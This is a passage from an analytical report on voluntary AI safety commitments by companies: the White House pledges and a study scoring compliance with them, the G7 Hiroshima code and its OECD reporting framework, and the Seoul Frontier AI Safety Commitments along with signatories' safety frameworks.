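| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 71% | 41% |
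| Help with society's challenges | 43% | 33% |

The high marks for watermarking mean little, because companies whose main models produce neither audio nor images got full marks by default. Without the watermarking indicators, the July average falls to about 64% and the September average to about 37%, so the default points make the two groups look more alike than they are.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The study scored each company's main model or system, whether or not the commitments covered it. For Microsoft that was Phi-4, a small model that would hardly count as more powerful than the industry's best. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have met the other seven without disclosing it.

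The study also judged the September companies partly by the July text. For the indicator on how many areas of risk a company tested, it quotes the sentence without the words "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and requires full coverage, which is stricter than what the eight had agreed to. But even if all eight had received this point, their average would have risen by only 3.3 percentage points.

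### Two averages that do not match

The study's published average for the September scores is 44.6%, but the scores listed in its text average about 43%. The averages differ because the text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, while the grid of individual scores, from which the published average follows, gives them 47% and 40%.

Palantir's three extra points are all for protecting model weights. The study awarded them by default, on the grounds that Palantir was not a frontier developer. Scale AI's extra point is for sharing information with other companies. This point appears in the grid, but the notes on Scale AI explain why the company should not get it.

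Palantir's default points also explain the other discrepancy. The average score for weight security is 17% in the abstract, which excludes Palantir's three points, and 22.9% in the results, which include them. The lower figure is preferable because Palantir has no weights to guard, so its points are not evidence of good security. That figure also agrees with the study's statement that eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap between the July and September groups.

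### Why the July group scored higher

Wang and colleagues considered whether the July signatories had just had more time to publish. They thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both groups had had more than 15 months, and suggested that the July group's business practices fit the commitments better. If so, this supports the suspicion that the text described what the incumbents were already doing.

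Company size is a poor alternative explanation for the scores. Apple is one of the largest companies in the world and came last. IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Adobe are also large, and none scored above 53.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic, both much younger, took the top two places. Size may still matter for small startups, which have few people to run a bounty programme or write reports.

Disclosure habits are a stronger rival explanation. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit for them because its documents did not show that they covered the required areas. Adobe and IBM lost the same point for much the same reason. All three companies were doing at least some of the work, and a fuller description might have been enough to earn the point.

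But the September companies were not generally secretive. IBM and Nvidia each scored 86% on public reporting, level with Google and above OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. They described what their models could do and how customers should use them. They also published safety test results, but these did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so they did not earn the point for safety evaluations. The developer of a model that handles office documents may have thought such tests unnecessary, and the September wording left that decision to the developer.

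This suggests a narrower version of the paper's explanation. The text fits companies that build large general-purpose models and offer them to the public, as most of the first seven did. The largest gap in the table is for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, which makes most sense for a system that millions of strangers can use and less sense for Palantir or Scale AI, regardless of when they signed.

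Inflection's score is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on joining early. Inflection was a model developer and signed in July, but it scored the same as Adobe and Stability AI. Cohere, another startup that develops language models, signed in September and scored 43.3%. Inflection's position was unusual, though, because Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of his staff in March 2024, nine months before the study's cut-off date.

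The leading companies did not comply with everything either. One year after the July ceremony, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". In that article, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, citing the programme's expansion to include model problems. Such disagreements are likely when the commitments are vague.

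The study cannot show whether companies adopted the practices before or after committing to them. It counted anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a red-teaming programme from that March earned the same point as one set up in 2024 to honour the commitment. To test whether the incumbents wrote their existing practices into the commitments, someone would have to score the same companies on what they were doing in June 2023, before any of them had signed.

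## The G7 code of conduct and the companies that report under it

In the week after the July ceremony, US Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through the G7 "to expand and internationalise these commitments". On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and long stretches of it match the July commitments almost word for word. No company signed the code at its launch, because it had no list of signatories.

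### Drafting and consultation, May to October 2023

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. That month the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager said the EU and the United States would have a draft of a voluntary code ready within weeks, according to Wallace in *US, allies prep voluntary AI code of conduct, Blinken says*. The idea of an international code therefore predates the White House commitments.

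Japan planned to give G7 ministers a draft code in September and to consult industry, academics and other governments at a forum in Kyoto on 9 October. The draft would distinguish between companies that develop, provide and use AI, according to *Japan's plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process* (2023), a note by the consultancy Access Partnership. The ministers met online on 7 September, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2023) listed the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a body of governments, as the invited international organisations.

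On 13 October the European Commission opened a survey on eleven draft principles that the ministers had already approved for consultation, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines to define EU position* reported. The code would set out these principles in more detail. The survey asked which organisations the principles should cover and how to monitor compliance, and the answers fed into the EU's position in the G7 talks. Companies had a week to reply, as the survey closed on 20 October, according to the law firm Wiggin. The leaders issued the finished code on 30 October.

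One trade body, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, did reply to the survey. The alliance represents small technology companies, and in *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* (2023) it said it had called for more ambition and for room for small companies in the AI market. It complained that developers of general-purpose models push risks and checking onto downstream businesses. Under the final code, developers should make their reports clear enough for those businesses to understand, but the drafters may have intended that anyway. No available account shows what any large AI developer asked for in Kyoto or in the survey.

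The G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the code, which companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse. Endorsing it involved no signature, so the OECD's later reporting system is the only way to trace companies' participation.

### The code beside the July text

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Four of them cover the same topics as the White House commitments on testing, model weights, content marking and public reports.

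| Subject | Close to identical | New in the G7 code | Dropped from the July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Most of the list of dangers: weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias | Threats to democracy and human rights; chain reactions that could affect a whole city; models that train other models; traceable data and decisions | The word "significant" before "attention" |
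| Weight security | An insider-threat programme on a par with protection for a company's most valuable secrets; secure storage against "unsanctioned release" | Physical security; protection for algorithms, servers and datasets; regular reviews | The promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property |
| Marking of content | Tools for checking whether content came from the company's system; an identifier for the model but not the user | All content, text included, "where technically feasible"; labels for AI systems that people interact with | Exemptions for assistants' default voices and for content that is obviously artificial |
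| Public reporting | Reports on every significant release, with limitations, suitable uses and test results | Risks to human rights; up-to-date technical documentation | Permission to withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish |

The two texts are similar even in their asides. Both warn testers that hacking skills can be useful in defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The G7 code also keeps a reference to "organizations making these commitments", although nobody had signed it. The phrase fits the earlier text, which seven companies had just accepted.

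Most of the verbs in the G7 code are weaker than those in the July commitments. The July companies *commit* to a bounty system for people who find flaws, while the G7 code encourages organisations to *consider* one. The code's scope is also vaguer, covering "the most advanced AI systems" rather than naming models to beat. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, think the G7 avoided a rigid definition so that the code could adapt as the technology changed. The lack of a rigid definition also lets a company decide for itself whether it is covered.

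The code leaves out the phrases on "use case" and on privacy laws and contracts that appear in the White House's September version. The code's drafters probably worked from the July wording. That would fit Japan's timetable, since the ministers met five days before the September version came out.

The July duties covered only unreleased weights, but the G7 code's sentence on secure storage has no such limit, a change the drafters may not have noticed. On a strict reading, Meta should therefore securely store files that anyone can download. The drafters are unlikely to have meant this, because the stated purpose is still to prevent unauthorised access and unsanctioned release. An open-weight developer with a say in the wording would probably have asked for the word "unreleased" back, so its absence is a small piece of evidence that no such developer had a say.

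The actions with no counterpart in the July commitments also suggest that the companies did not write the code. The eleventh encourages developers to respect copyright and manage the quality of their training data, two subjects on which the White House had obtained no commitments. The clause is mild, but it seems unlikely that any of the seven July signatories would have asked for it. Under the code, organisations should also publish their risk management policies and help develop international technical standards.

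The likeness therefore shows US government influence, and in this case official statements support that conclusion too. Blinken and Raimondo announced the plan in July. *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust* (2024), part of the State Department's international strategy, says that the United States "internationalized and expanded on" the commitments through the G7. A few phrases could have come into the commitments from other G7 governments, because the White House had consulted all of them before July, but that would not easily explain the reference to "making these commitments".

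The claim that companies wrote the G7 code is weaker and more indirect. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI probably helped shape the July commitments. If they did, some of their wording reached the other G7 governments through those commitments, without the companies having to ask. Nobody has produced evidence that these or any other companies edited the code.

### How companies helped to write the questionnaire

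In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was applying the code. Seventeen organisations, named in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, joined a task force to help develop a questionnaire. Eight were US companies or parts of them: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other companies were NEC and NTT from Japan, Mistral AI from France, iGenius and Leonardo from Italy, and OpenText from Canada. The remaining three organisations were two research institutes and SaferAI, a French non-profit.

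The OECD then tested the draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries, in a pilot that began on 9 or 19 July 2024 (the Italian presidency's two accounts differ) and ended on 6 September. The G7 decided to keep the submissions confidential, so the testers' names are not public. France and Italy are not among the ten countries, so Mistral, iGenius and Leonardo apparently did not test the questionnaire they had helped to design. At the questionnaire's launch, OECD (2025) described some of the world's largest AI developers as "instrumental" in the pilot.

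What the testers wanted is public, because the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) counted their requests:

- Fourteen asked for fewer repetitive questions.
- Thirteen asked for more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks".
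- Six wanted a better fit with other voluntary texts, such as the White House and Seoul commitments.
- Six wanted to know what would happen to their answers, and four of these worried about confidential information.

Some testers also suggested that a company might choose to have its answers appear only in aggregate.

The first working version, which the G7 settled in December 2024, had 39 questions in seven parts. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025, and their findings give some idea of which of the testers' requests succeeded. A third of the reports relied heavily on links, so the testers seem to have got the formatting they wanted. Reports had no page limit and ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third referred readers back to earlier answers, which suggests that much repetition remained.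 The OECD publishes every answer in full, so the testers who wanted aggregate results did not get them.

These requests concerned the work of filling in a form and the risk of publishing it, and none would have changed what a company had to do to its models.

### Who has filed reports

When the OECD launched the questionnaire on 7 February 2025, thirteen companies, seven Japanese and six American, pledged to report. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) lists the first 19 organisations that did. They include all thirteen companies except Amazon, which filed at the end of October. The list also includes a school, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

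By the end of November 2026 the OECD register contained 60 reports from 44 organisations:

| Country | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026 | Filed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Denmark, India, Israel, Luxembourg and Romania | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** | **44** |

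The register omits the name of one US organisation in each year. In 2025 it was Google, which is on the list of first reporters, and in 2026 it was probably Google again. If the 2026 organisation was a different one, the total is 45.

Japanese organisations outnumber American ones, but most are in different businesses. Five of the nine US reporters are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all among the leading developers of general-purpose models. Seven of the eleven Japanese reporters are large telecoms, electronics or internet groups (Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten and SoftBank) for which AI models are one line of business among many. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, is more like the five US developers, as are Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel.

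Japan's lead is probably due in large part to its government, which started the process and kept promoting it. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at eleven of the first 19 organizations to report, seven of them Japanese and four American. Some said they reported to be seen by international bodies, others to win regulators' trust and influence policy, and those selling to businesses wanted something to show their customers. The Japanese companies may also have had a domestic motive, because parliament was considering an AI bill during the interviews. Several of them had trouble coordinating the answers across departments, while some other interviewees could mostly rearrange material they had already published.

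The French total has a different explanation. All ten French organisations filed in 2026, after the OECD launched a simpler questionnaire in Paris under France's G7 presidency. They include the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi, but not Mistral, France's best-known model developer.

Meta, Nvidia and xAI have not reported under the code, and neither has any organisation from Britain or Italy, both G7 members. Chinese developers could not report in the first cycle. Bogen and colleagues found that a reporter had to come from a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, and China met none of these conditions.

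In May 2026, OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to file a report on the new form. Only 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral, Preferred Networks and SoftBank were among those that had not.

Filing a report also commits a company to less than signing does. The OECD does not check the answers, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A company can truthfully report that it takes hardly any of the code's eleven actions.

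### Changes for companies that use other people's models

The 2024 pilot did little for companies that build on or use other developers' models. None of the requests counted by the Italian presidency concerned these companies' position, and every company got the same 39 questions in the first version. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Bogen and colleagues found that business-software vendors had little to say about training data, and that small specialists in particular lacked information about the models they relied on. Of the 24 reports, eight were written from a developer's point of view and six from a deployer's, while the other ten mixed the two or took another approach.

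The OECD changed this in the second version, which it launched on 28 May 2026 after another pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. Japan had intended to draw much the same distinction in the code nearly three years earlier.

This time the requests for a change are documented. In the spring of 2025, interviewees told Ema and colleagues that they did not know whether to answer as developers or as users. The researchers took their findings to an OECD workshop that June. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues recommended separate guidance for model providers and deployers, and the new form followed four months later. In *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD credits "stakeholder feedback" and the second pilot. The interviewees are anonymous,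 so nobody can trace the change to a particular company, and the academics may have influenced it as much as the businesses did. Still, this record is much better evidence of users changing a text than anything from the White House process.

The mix of reporters also changed. In 2025, 17 of the 25 were leading US model developers, smaller developers of language models, or big telecoms, electronics and IT groups. In 2026, only 13 of the 35 were. The other 22 were mostly software vendors, consultancies and small firms that make AI applications, along with RATP and the school. The OECD had wanted more small and medium-sized companies to report, and more did, but this makes the register less informative about the frontier developers for whom the G7 wrote the code.

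### Rule-makers for the form, rule-takers for the code

Some companies helped with the questionnaire and then answered it, but they had to take the code as it stood. NTT sat on the task force, so it had a chance to influence the questions before the G7 settled them, and it has reported twice. But there is no sign that NTT could change any of the code's eleven actions, which were already final. NEC is in the same position. So are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, except that part of the code's wording may come from commitments they had helped to shape.

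KDDI, Rakuten and Salesforce were not on the task force. Any of them may have been among the 20 testers, and Salesforce and KDDI may have asked for half the changes on the list, but because the testers are unnamed, all three companies count as rule-takers for both texts. Joining the pilot would not be enough to change that, since a tester who asks for bullet points has some influence over a form but has not written rules for AI.

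The form itself determines how much a company has to reveal. Many of its questions ask whether an organisation does something, and Bogen and colleagues found that these drew little detail about how. They also found that some developers of large models, though well able to answer fully, gave short replies and pointed to their own published policies. It is unknown whether task-force members asked for questions of this kind, but companies have resisted comparison. Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo with officials, academics and most of their interviewees. Some participants objected strongly, and the researchers advised against simple scores.

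The members of the task force that helped design the form were not committed to using it. By late 2025 fewer than half of the 17 had reported, according to Bogen and colleagues, whereas most of the developers and deployers in a separate group of the process's public supporters had. OpenText has filed since. Databricks, Meta and Mistral, which helped design the form and have all published model weights, had still not reported by the end of November 2026, though Mistral has promised a report. Three companies are too few to show that the questionnaire suits closed-model developers better.

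## The Seoul commitments of 2024: from a small group to twenty companies

Two days after the G7 leaders issued their code, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had already asked several companies to describe how they handled dangerous models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen named companies promised to do part of what it had asked.

### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

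In September 2023 Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Californian research institute MIRI, names the same seven as the companies Britain had asked. Neither list includes Stability AI, which is based in London. If Google DeepMind counts as Google, the seven are also the companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023.

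Six of the nine areas repeated subjects from the White House text, such as red-teaming and the security of model weights. The other three were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which later became the core of the Seoul text. Under responsible capability scaling, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a developer decides in advance which risks to watch for, whom to tell if they appear, and how dangerous a model must be before work slows or stops.

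The government said several companies were already doing this, but only Anthropic had published such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea to its own work earlier in 2023 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

The UK government also issued guidance on the nine areas and said it had worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout the drafting, but it did not name the companies. That statement is the best evidence that any company influenced the government's thinking before Seoul, although it concerns a document that predates the Seoul commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 recommended practices in the guidance and found that the leading companies were not meeting them.

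On the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies discussed government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, omits xAI. Mistral and xAI, both new companies, had not signed the White House text.

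Pinsent Masons described the outcome as a "landmark new agreement" for officials to examine models before and after release. The published statement is much weaker. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, but the statement does not require any company to hand over a model, so it gave officials little to hold developers to. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

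### Who drafted the Seoul text

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. No draft is public, and neither government has said which companies saw one. The official announcement credits the commitments to the governments in one place and to the companies in another. It also includes statements from company representatives, which offer a little evidence about who wrote the commitments.

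In the UK government announcement, a named executive, founder or adviser from thirteen of the sixteen companies praised the text. Most signatories therefore knew roughly what it contained before it was announced, but this does not show that they saw it while the wording could still be changed.

None of the thirteen claimed to have written any of the commitments. Amazon and OpenAI said they endorsed them, and G42, an AI group from Abu Dhabi, was "proud to join this coalition". Aidan Gomez of Cohere thanked the two governments for their leadership in "developing a framework", and METR's Beth Barnes credited them with establishing the commitments. These statements suggest that officials wrote the text, but they are not strong evidence, since thanking the hosts is also a courtesy.

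Gomez said in his statement that he was encouraged that Britain and the industry were paying more attention to misinformation, data security and bias. The Seoul text is about severe risks and mentions neither misinformation nor bias. Either Cohere had no say over the text's subject, or it asked for a different one and didn't get it, or it never asked for one.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says that the commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commitments do resemble those frameworks, but all three were public by then, so British officials could have borrowed from them without showing anyone a draft of the commitments. The three companies influenced the content and are the most likely rule-makers, but no document shows that they had a chance to change the wording.

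The same summit produced a second company text, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* reported that fourteen companies, including Google, IBM, Naver and Samsung, agreed to it on 22 May. The pledge covers safety, the growth of the AI industry and help for vulnerable people, and its list of signatories differs from the first text's.

### Sixteen companies, then twenty

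The table lists each signatory's main business and whether it had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR. A *safety framework* is a company's policy on which risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches that level.

| Company | Country | Main business | Signed | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Cloud, retail | May 2024 | Yes |
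| Anthropic | United States | Closed models | May 2024 | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Models for businesses | May 2024 | Yes |
| G42 | UAE | AI and cloud services | May 2024 | Yes |
| Google | United States | Closed models, cloud, search | May 2024 | Yes |
| IBM | United States | Business software | May 2024 | No, but a summary of existing practices |
| Inflection | United States | AI startup | May 2024 | No |
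| Meta | United States | Social media, open-weight models | May 2024 | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | Cloud, software | May 2024 | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Open-weight and closed models | May 2024 | No |
| Naver | South Korea | Internet search, own models | May 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Closed models | May 2024 | Yes |
| Samsung | South Korea | Electronics | May 2024 | No, but one for on-device AI |
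| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Government research, open-weight models | May 2024 | No |
| xAI | United States | AI startup, own models | May 2024 | Yes |
| Zhipu | China | Language models | May 2024 | No |
| Magic | United States | Startup automating coding | February 2025 | Yes |
| MiniMax | China | Language models, character chatbots | February 2025 | No |
| Nvidia | United States | Chips | February 2025 | Yes |
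| 01.AI | China | Open-weight models | February 2025 | No |

Seven of the first sixteen signatories were based outside the United States, compared with two of the fifteen that signed the White House text in 2023. All seven companies that signed the White House text in July 2023 also signed the Seoul commitments. Of the eight that joined them that September, only Cohere and IBM signed in May 2024, and Nvidia followed nine months later. Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI never signed. Most of them build on other companies' models, so a text about the most advanced models may have had little relevance to them. They may also not have been invited.

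The last four companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the opening of the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing a framework. The wording of the commitments seems to have stayed the same. The UK government log lists only new names, and four passages that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes from the commitments exactly match a copy from September 2024. There is no sign that the new companies asked for changes.

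### How the commitments work

The promises cover only "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A company whose models are some way behind the leaders may therefore have few duties. This definition is closer to the White House's July threshold than to its September one.

For a model that is covered, a company promises to:

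1. Assess the risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it, and check how close the model is to them.
3. Explain how it will choose safeguards to keep the risk below those thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better security for unreleased weights.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. The company may go on developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would be below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.
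5. Publish a safety framework covering these steps before the summit in France.

Companies also promise to keep improving their methods, to give staff responsibility for the work, and to explain how outsiders are involved. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments", because a finding about what a model can do triggers a response the company has already chosen.

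Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, and tests show that its new model could do so. The company adds filters and tests the model again. It may release the model only if the filters block that help. Open-weight developers have a harder problem, because people who download the weights can remove many safeguards, but the commitments apply the same rule to them.

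The company chooses the threshold. It should get "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it decided, but no government has to approve the threshold. A second company with an identical model could set its threshold at helping experts invent an entirely new weapon, and then release the model with no extra filters. Both companies would have kept their promise.

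Even the requirement to explain thresholds has proved difficult to meet. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, noted in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) that Anthropic had not said how it set its thresholds. Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons risks.

On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union set out to develop shared thresholds before the summit in France, according to the law firm Freshfields. But the companies' frameworks were due by the same summit, so companies had to choose their own thresholds before they knew what the governments would propose.

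*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI companies design the commitments, define the risks and select the criteria for judging them. No public evidence proves that companies designed the Seoul text, but they do define the risks and select the criteria. This has become more important since 2024 because a threshold that a company chose for itself can now become its legal duty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

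### Which earlier policy each part resembles

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement.

| Part of the Seoul text | Closest earlier policy |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | All three: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's risk levels, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels |
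| Checking how close a model is to a threshold | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both planned tests that would give early warning |
| Continuing only if the remaining risk is low enough | OpenAI, which scored a model's risk again after adding safeguards |
| A promise to stop | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Security for unreleased weights | All three, and the White House text |
| Advice from home governments on thresholds | No close match |

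The fourth paragraph of the Seoul text is the one that most closely resembles a single company's design, OpenAI's. It says signatories may "further develop and deploy" a model only if the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is below the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the company would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower.

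Anthropic had made the plainest promise to stop. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in these policies, quotes its commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. The first version of Google DeepMind's policy was looser because it allowed extra precautions instead of a pause.

The Seoul text is more flexible than any of the three. A company can define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, by the safeguards in place or by where people will use the model. This flexibility would make sense if the drafters wanted one text to fit several existing policies, but they might also have wanted to make room for a phone manufacturer and a government research institute.

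The three companies could comply largely by keeping their existing safety policies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) observes that the frameworks promised at Seoul would contain the core elements of those policies. In the announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". By signing, most of the other thirteen companies committed to writing such a policy from scratch in under nine months.

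This gave the three companies an advantage, but it doesn't prove they sought one. METR, which had no models to sell, had promoted the same design, and the British government had recommended it in October 2023. In early 2024, an official looking for a practical way to limit severe risks had few other worked examples to copy.

### Whether the longer list weakened the text

The Seoul text was in some ways stricter than the White House text, although having more signatories usually weakens a text because the wording has to suit the least willing of them. The White House text had no thresholds and no condition for stopping, so a company could keep its promises and still release a model that had done badly in tests. Under the Seoul text, the same company would have to hold the model back if the danger was above its threshold and it had no adequate safeguard. Companies also promised at Seoul to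 publish a framework by a fixed date, which was easier for outsiders to check than most of the White House commitments.

One early review, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, said it was tempting to call the text "the best possible commitment short of all committing to a specific RSP", meaning a responsible scaling policy like Anthropic's. It also warned that few people paid attention to what such policies contained or whether companies followed them.

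The older promises became less detailed, however. The Seoul text reduces all eight White House commitments to a single sentence of "best practices". It keeps much of the original phrasing, including "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and "audio or visual content". The second phrase leaves out text, which the G7 code had added to the content to be marked, so the drafters probably worked from the White House version here. Red-teaming now covers "severe and novel threats", without the earlier list that included bias. Companies no longer promise to protect weights as carefully as their most valuable secrets, and they only "work toward" sharing information.

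The Seoul text also omitted two parts of Britain's own request from October 2023. One was control of training data, which the White House had also failed to obtain, and the other was saying whom a company would notify when it found a serious risk. Under the Seoul text, a company should share detailed information with its government "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, but it has no duty to report that a model has reached a threshold.

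These losses may have come from adding more signatories, but there are other explanations. The text is short, and a sentence that repeats eight older promises was bound to lose detail. The G7 governments had already weakened many of the White House verbs in a code that no company had to sign. The seven American companies could also have wanted freedom over their own thresholds without any influence from the newcomers. The July 2023 text, which only those seven had to accept, had already left decisions about release to them.

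The Seoul text, which Chinese, Gulf, French and Korean companies signed, was stronger than the White House text on when to stop developing or deploying a model, but weaker on day-to-day practice. A draft from before these companies joined would show whether they influenced either change.

### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites a civil society tracker that found six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

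In the latest full count, as of December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, ten from the original group and two that joined later. Nine of the eleven American companies had published one, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published. METR's count includes no Chinese signatory. Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its next review.

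Counting all twelve frameworks as compliance is generous, because METR found all of the central elements in only six: capability thresholds, a condition for halting deployment and a condition for halting development. Those six belong to Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This test is slightly stricter than the Seoul text, which lets a company base its thresholds on something other than capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve on 65 criteria and reached a similar verdict, finding the promises so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

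**Meta** covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and no safeguard can reduce the risk. The threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This test suits a company that publishes weights, since a model is less likely to meet it once competitors have released something similar. It is also a reasonable measure of the harm one more release would add. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that Meta listed possible safeguards, such as releasing a model in stages, but did not commit to a set it would always apply.

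**xAI** had only a draft framework when METR published an early version of its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and finished the framework later. The framework sets numerical thresholds but says the company "may utilize" them. METR lists it among the frameworks that include a condition for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Both assessments can be correct if the framework contains a condition for halting deployment but no way of applying it. Eight months earlier, the institute had listed the framework as "substantially implemented", based on xAI's own survey response.

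**Cohere** published a framework that matches what Gomez had said in Seoul. According to METR, it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting. Those four risks are sensible concerns for a company that sells models to businesses, but they are a poor fit for commitments about severe risks. Cohere seems to have addressed the risks it preferred to discuss.

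The two Korean companies responded differently. Naver, which trains its own large models, published a framework on misuse and loss of control. It includes a condition for halting deployment, although METR found no capability thresholds in it. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or another appliance. METR (2025), an earlier edition of METR's comparison, mentioned it as a similar document, but METR does not count it as a framework for severe risks. Samsung has a fair excuse if none of its models matched the best in the world, because the Seoul commitments would then not have applied to any of them.

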